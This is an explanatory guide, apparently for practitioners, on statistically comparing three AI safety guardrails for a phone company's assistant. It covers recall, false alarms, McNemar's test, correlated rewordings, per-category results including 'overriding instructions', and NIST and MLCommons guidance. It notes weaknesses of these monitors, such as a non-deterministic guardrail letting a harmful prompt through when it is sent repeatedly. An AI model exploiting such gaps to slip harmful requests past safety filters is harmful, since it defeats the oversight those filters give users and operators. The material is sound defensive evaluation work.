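The company first runs a few messages through each guardrail and reads the raw outputs. It then runs each guardrail on a public test for which the developer has published a score. NAAIMES recommends this check because a wrong template or a compressed copy of a model can lower the results without causing a visible error. If A scores 60% where its developer reported 85%, the company checks its own set-up for faults before blaming A.

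Each guardrail then runs on the final prompts twice, once with default and once with tuned settings, to show how much the tuning is worth. For the tuned run, every guardrail receives the company's policy, two days of work and a threshold that flags about 0.5% of the harmless messages in the tuning set:

| Guardrail | Recall, default | False alarms per 10,000, default | Recall, tuned | False alarms per 10,000, tuned |
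|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 31 | 90% | 50 |
| B | 93% | 410 | 88% | 47 |
| C | 61% | 8 | 76% | 52 |

B has the highest recall with default settings, but it flags 4.1% of harmless messages, four times the company's limit. A has slightly higher recall than B when their false positive rates are roughly equal.

Tuning each guardrail separately can be fair when testers want to know what each one is capable of. NAAIMES allows testers to adapt prompts and settings to each model for this purpose, as long as they always score outputs in the same way.

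### How many harmless messages are enough

The company originally planned to use 1,000 logged messages in the final run. Suppose A had wrongly flagged five of them, a rate of 0.5%. Another 1,000 messages might have produced three false alarms, or nine. Testers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate at least 95% of the time over many repeated tests.

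For five false alarms in 1,000 messages, the interval runs from about 0.16 to 1.16%. The company could not have been confident that A met its 1% limit, even though the measured rate was only half of that. With 50 false alarms in 10,000, the same rate has an interval of 0.37 to 0.66%, well below the limit. Ten times as many messages make the interval only about three times narrower, so greater precision soon takes a lot of labeling unless most of the messages need no label.

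### Whether A's lead over B is real

In the tuned run, A catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and B catches 880. The totals alone can't show whether A would also lead on another 1,000 prompts of the same kind. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of verdicts on the same items, uses only the prompts that one guardrail caught and the other missed. If *b* is the number that only A caught and *c* the number that only B caught, the statistic is

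$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two guardrails were equally good, each of these prompts would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A value above 3.84 would then occur less than 5% of the time, which is the usual limit for calling a difference statistically significant. Two different patterns fit the same totals:

| Caught by both | Only by A | Only by B | By neither | McNemar's statistic |
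|---|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 400 / 100 = 4.0 |
| 780 | 120 | 100 | 0 | 400 / 220 = 1.8 |

Only the 60 to 40 split passes, because 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin would be a little surprising, while 120 in 220 would not. A lead of the same size is therefore easier to confirm when two guardrails mostly miss the same prompts.

The company's results have the 60 to 40 split, but that lead barely passes the test. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least this uneven, which is above the 5% cutoff. Comparing three pairs of guardrails also creates more chances for a fluke. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the required test statistic to about 5.7, so A and B are best described as close overall.

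*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* applied this correction to all 45 pairs of its ten guardrails, so a difference counted as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.1%. Its results also show why readers shouldn't judge a lead by whether two intervals overlap. The accuracy intervals for Qwen3Guard (83.4 to 87.1%) and WildGuard (80.8 to 84.8%) overlap, yet McNemar's test found a clear difference. Separate intervals don't account for both guardrails having judged the same prompts.

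The company could have used a power analysis, which NAAIMES also recommends, to work out in advance how many prompts it needed. If A's true lead is two percentage points and the guardrails differ on 10% of prompts, a test with 1,000 harmful prompts has only about an even chance of detecting the lead at the 5% significance level. For an 80% chance, the company would need about 2,000 prompts, or about 4,300 if the guardrails differ on 22%. Doubling the number of prompts to detect a two-point lead may not be worthwhile, particularly since the company cares more about account takeover.

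### Near-duplicates and repeated runs

These calculations assume the prompts are independent. Suppose the company had written only 200 harmful prompts and asked a language model to reword each one four times, for a total of 1,000. If each guardrail always gives all five versions of a prompt the same verdict, the 800 rewordings add no information. Counting each original prompt once reduces the 60 to 40 split to 12 to 8, and McNemar's statistic falls from 4.0 to 0.8.

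Usually the versions will agree often but not always. If each group has *m* versions and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With five versions of each prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between versions, 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 333 independent ones. The same problem affects harmless prompts. If five false alarms are all versions of one question about unlocking a phone, they amount to one false alarm in 200 independent cases, and the interval is about 0.01 to 2.8% instead of 0.16 to 1.16%.

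Rewordings still help show whether a guardrail depends on particular phrases. The company can keep them if it treats each group of rewordings as one case in its statistics. It must also put each whole group in either the tuning set or the final set, or some final prompts will be rewordings of prompts used for tuning.

Some guardrails can return different verdicts on the same text. In the robustness study, Young allowed some randomness in the outputs but ran each prompt only once, so the results can't show how much the verdicts would vary. A guardrail with 90% recall might miss the same tenth of the harmful prompts every time, or it might miss each harmful prompt one time in ten. In the second case, someone who sent the same harmful prompt ten times would have a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Running a few hundred prompts five times each would show which of these is happening.

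NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement of new guidance, distinguishes two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. If A and B always repeat their verdicts, A was certainly better on these 1,000 prompts, by 20. McNemar's test assesses whether A would also be better on similar prompts. NIST compared 22 language models and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

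Neither measure applies to kinds of prompts that weren't in the test. If the company's staff wrote all the attacks in polite English, no interval can show how A would do on slang.

### Vendor comments and the published report

Before the final run, the company sends each vendor its settings and the tuning prompts, because a vendor can spot a set-up mistake that outsiders would miss. After the run, each vendor has two weeks to comment on 50 of its product's errors. Vendors will mostly dispute labels that lowered their scores, so for each product the company also rechecks 50 randomly chosen verdicts that it had scored as correct. It retires every prompt shown to a vendor.

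It then reports recall by category, because an average can hide the category that matters most to a particular buyer:

| Harm | Prompts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | 300 | 80% | 92% | 75% |
| Other customers' data | 250 | 94% | 90% | 76% |
| Overriding instructions | 250 | 94% | 78% | 74% |
| Threats against staff | 200 | 95% | 92% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 88% | 76% |

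A leads in three categories and overall, but B is much better on account takeover. Of the 300 prompts in that category, B alone caught 37 and A alone caught one, so McNemar's statistic is about 34. The difference would still be significant after correcting for all 12 comparisons between pairs of guardrails in the four categories. The company had named account takeover in advance, so it chooses B.

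An overlap table shows what a second guardrail would add:

| Guardrails that caught the prompt | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 690 |
| A and B only | 150 |
| A and C only | 30 |
| B and C only | 20 |
| A only | 30 |
| B only | 20 |
| C only | 20 |
| None | 40 |

Adding either B or C to A would catch 40 more prompts, even though C came last. A and B together would catch 94%, but if their false alarms never overlapped, they would wrongly flag 0.97% of harmless messages, just under the limit. The company should also check how much B would catch alone at a threshold that produced as many false alarms as the pair.

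Attackers adapt and vendors update their products, so the report lists the version of each guardrail and a date for a retest. The retest is due in six months, or sooner if the policy or the chosen guardrail changes.

### What the steps cost and what official guidance says

The costs below are rough estimates for the phone company, with seven-hour days, five minutes to write a pair of messages and half a minute for each label:

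| Step | Working days | Closest official or consortium advice |
|---|---|---|
| State the decision and draft the report | 2 | NAAIMES: define the purpose and preregister |
| Fix the policy | 3 | NAAIMES: define exactly what the test measures |
| Assemble the material and keep part private | 11 | NAAIMES: choose suitable existing tests and consider private items |
| Label twice | 10 | NAAIMES: check automatic graders against people on a sample |
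| Run default and tuned settings | 6 | NAAIMES: tune on separate data |
| Invite vendor comments | 2, plus two weeks of waiting | No equivalent in NAAIMES |
| Analyse and publish | 3 | NIST: say which kind of accuracy the result measures |
| Retest with new private prompts | About 15 each time | MLCommons: compare only results from the same version and language |

The first comparison takes about 37 working days, more than half of them for writing and labelling. A company that can't spare that much time could save the most by testing fewer categories. Skipping the private prompts would save little time, because somebody would still have to write or collect others.

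NAAIMES agrees with most of the procedure but didn't write its advice for guardrail comparisons. Its advice covers tests that a program grades, but leaves out safeguard testing, building new tests and interpreting results, all of which the phone company has to do. In January 2026, NIST published a broader draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with a section on analysing and reporting results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for claims that go no further than the test. It also notes that automated benchmarks work best on stable tasks with verifiable answers. Guardrail tests fit that description badly because people disagree about what is harmful and attackers keep changing their wording.

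Newer NIST work addresses some of the gaps. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, an August 2026 draft from NIST, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, much as the phone company does. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme will focus first on models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

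MLCommons runs a finished benchmark, AILuminate, rather than advising others how to run one. It has 12,000 public practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for official tests. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* explains that the benchmark scores replies, either from a model alone or from a whole system that includes guardrails. A good grade for a whole system therefore doesn't show whether the guardrail contributed anything, because the chatbot may have refused by itself. The phone company could find out by testing its assistant with and without B. Evaluators agree that whole systems should be tested, but UK AISI describes how best to do so as an open question.

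Automatic grading makes tests on this scale affordable but adds errors. The grader in MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark has a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. Assuming that these are shares of the truly unsafe and truly safe replies, a chatbot that gave unsafe replies 10% of the time would appear to do so 35% of the time:

$$0.10 \times 0.829 + 0.90 \times 0.297 \approx 0.35$$

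The grader's errors would also shrink a true ten-point difference between two chatbots to about five points. Rankings can still be correct if the errors affect all chatbots equally, but the reported rates are unreliable. MLCommons warns that results vary considerably, that its prompts are artificial and that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who quotes an official grade to state the system, the benchmark version, the language and the date they looked it up. These are good rules for quoting any ranking. The guidelines also forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, including those from the practice prompts. This stops vendors from advertising flattering practice scores, but it also stops outside researchers from publishing practice results that cast doubt on an official grade.

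### Questions for a published ranking

Most readers will see only a ranking and will have to work out how much care went into it. These questions cover the most common problems:

- Who ran the test, who paid for it and how many versions did each vendor enter?
- Whose policy do the labels follow, and did the guardrails receive that policy?
- Could the developers have seen the prompts?
- Did each guardrail run in its own format, and who chose its threshold?
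- How many harmless texts did each guardrail flag, and do those texts resemble your users' messages?
- How many independent prompts does the lead rest on, and does it survive a paired test?
- Who leads on the harm that would cost you the most?
- Which versions did the testers run, and when?

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* names NVIDIA, which makes guardrails, as its partner. It also states that Artificial Analysis did the analysis independently and that the comparison falls short of one of the company's full benchmarks. The three datasets are public, so a reader should still ask which guardrails had trained on them or on similar texts. Artificial Analysis also wrote the instructions that turned two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models into guardrails, and different instructions might change those models' results.

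*IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, from IBM Research, reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on the leaderboard of GuardBench, the collection of 40 datasets. The leaderboard comes from a third party, which is a point in its favour. But a vendor whose best model ranks third can fill several places by entering similar versions, so the gap to the best competitor is a better measure of quality than the number of places. An average over 40 datasets also doesn't show the phone company which guardrail is best at spotting account fraud.

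The phone company can defend this claim: "In October 2026, on 300 private English prompts about account takeover, the tested version of B flagged 92% (95% interval 88 to 95%) and A flagged 80% (75 to 84%), with both set to flag about 0.5% of our customers' harmless messages." It can't defend "B stops 92% of account fraud", because its staff wrote or collected the prompts, real fraudsters will try other wordings once B is in place, and some will phone the call centre, where there is no guardrail.
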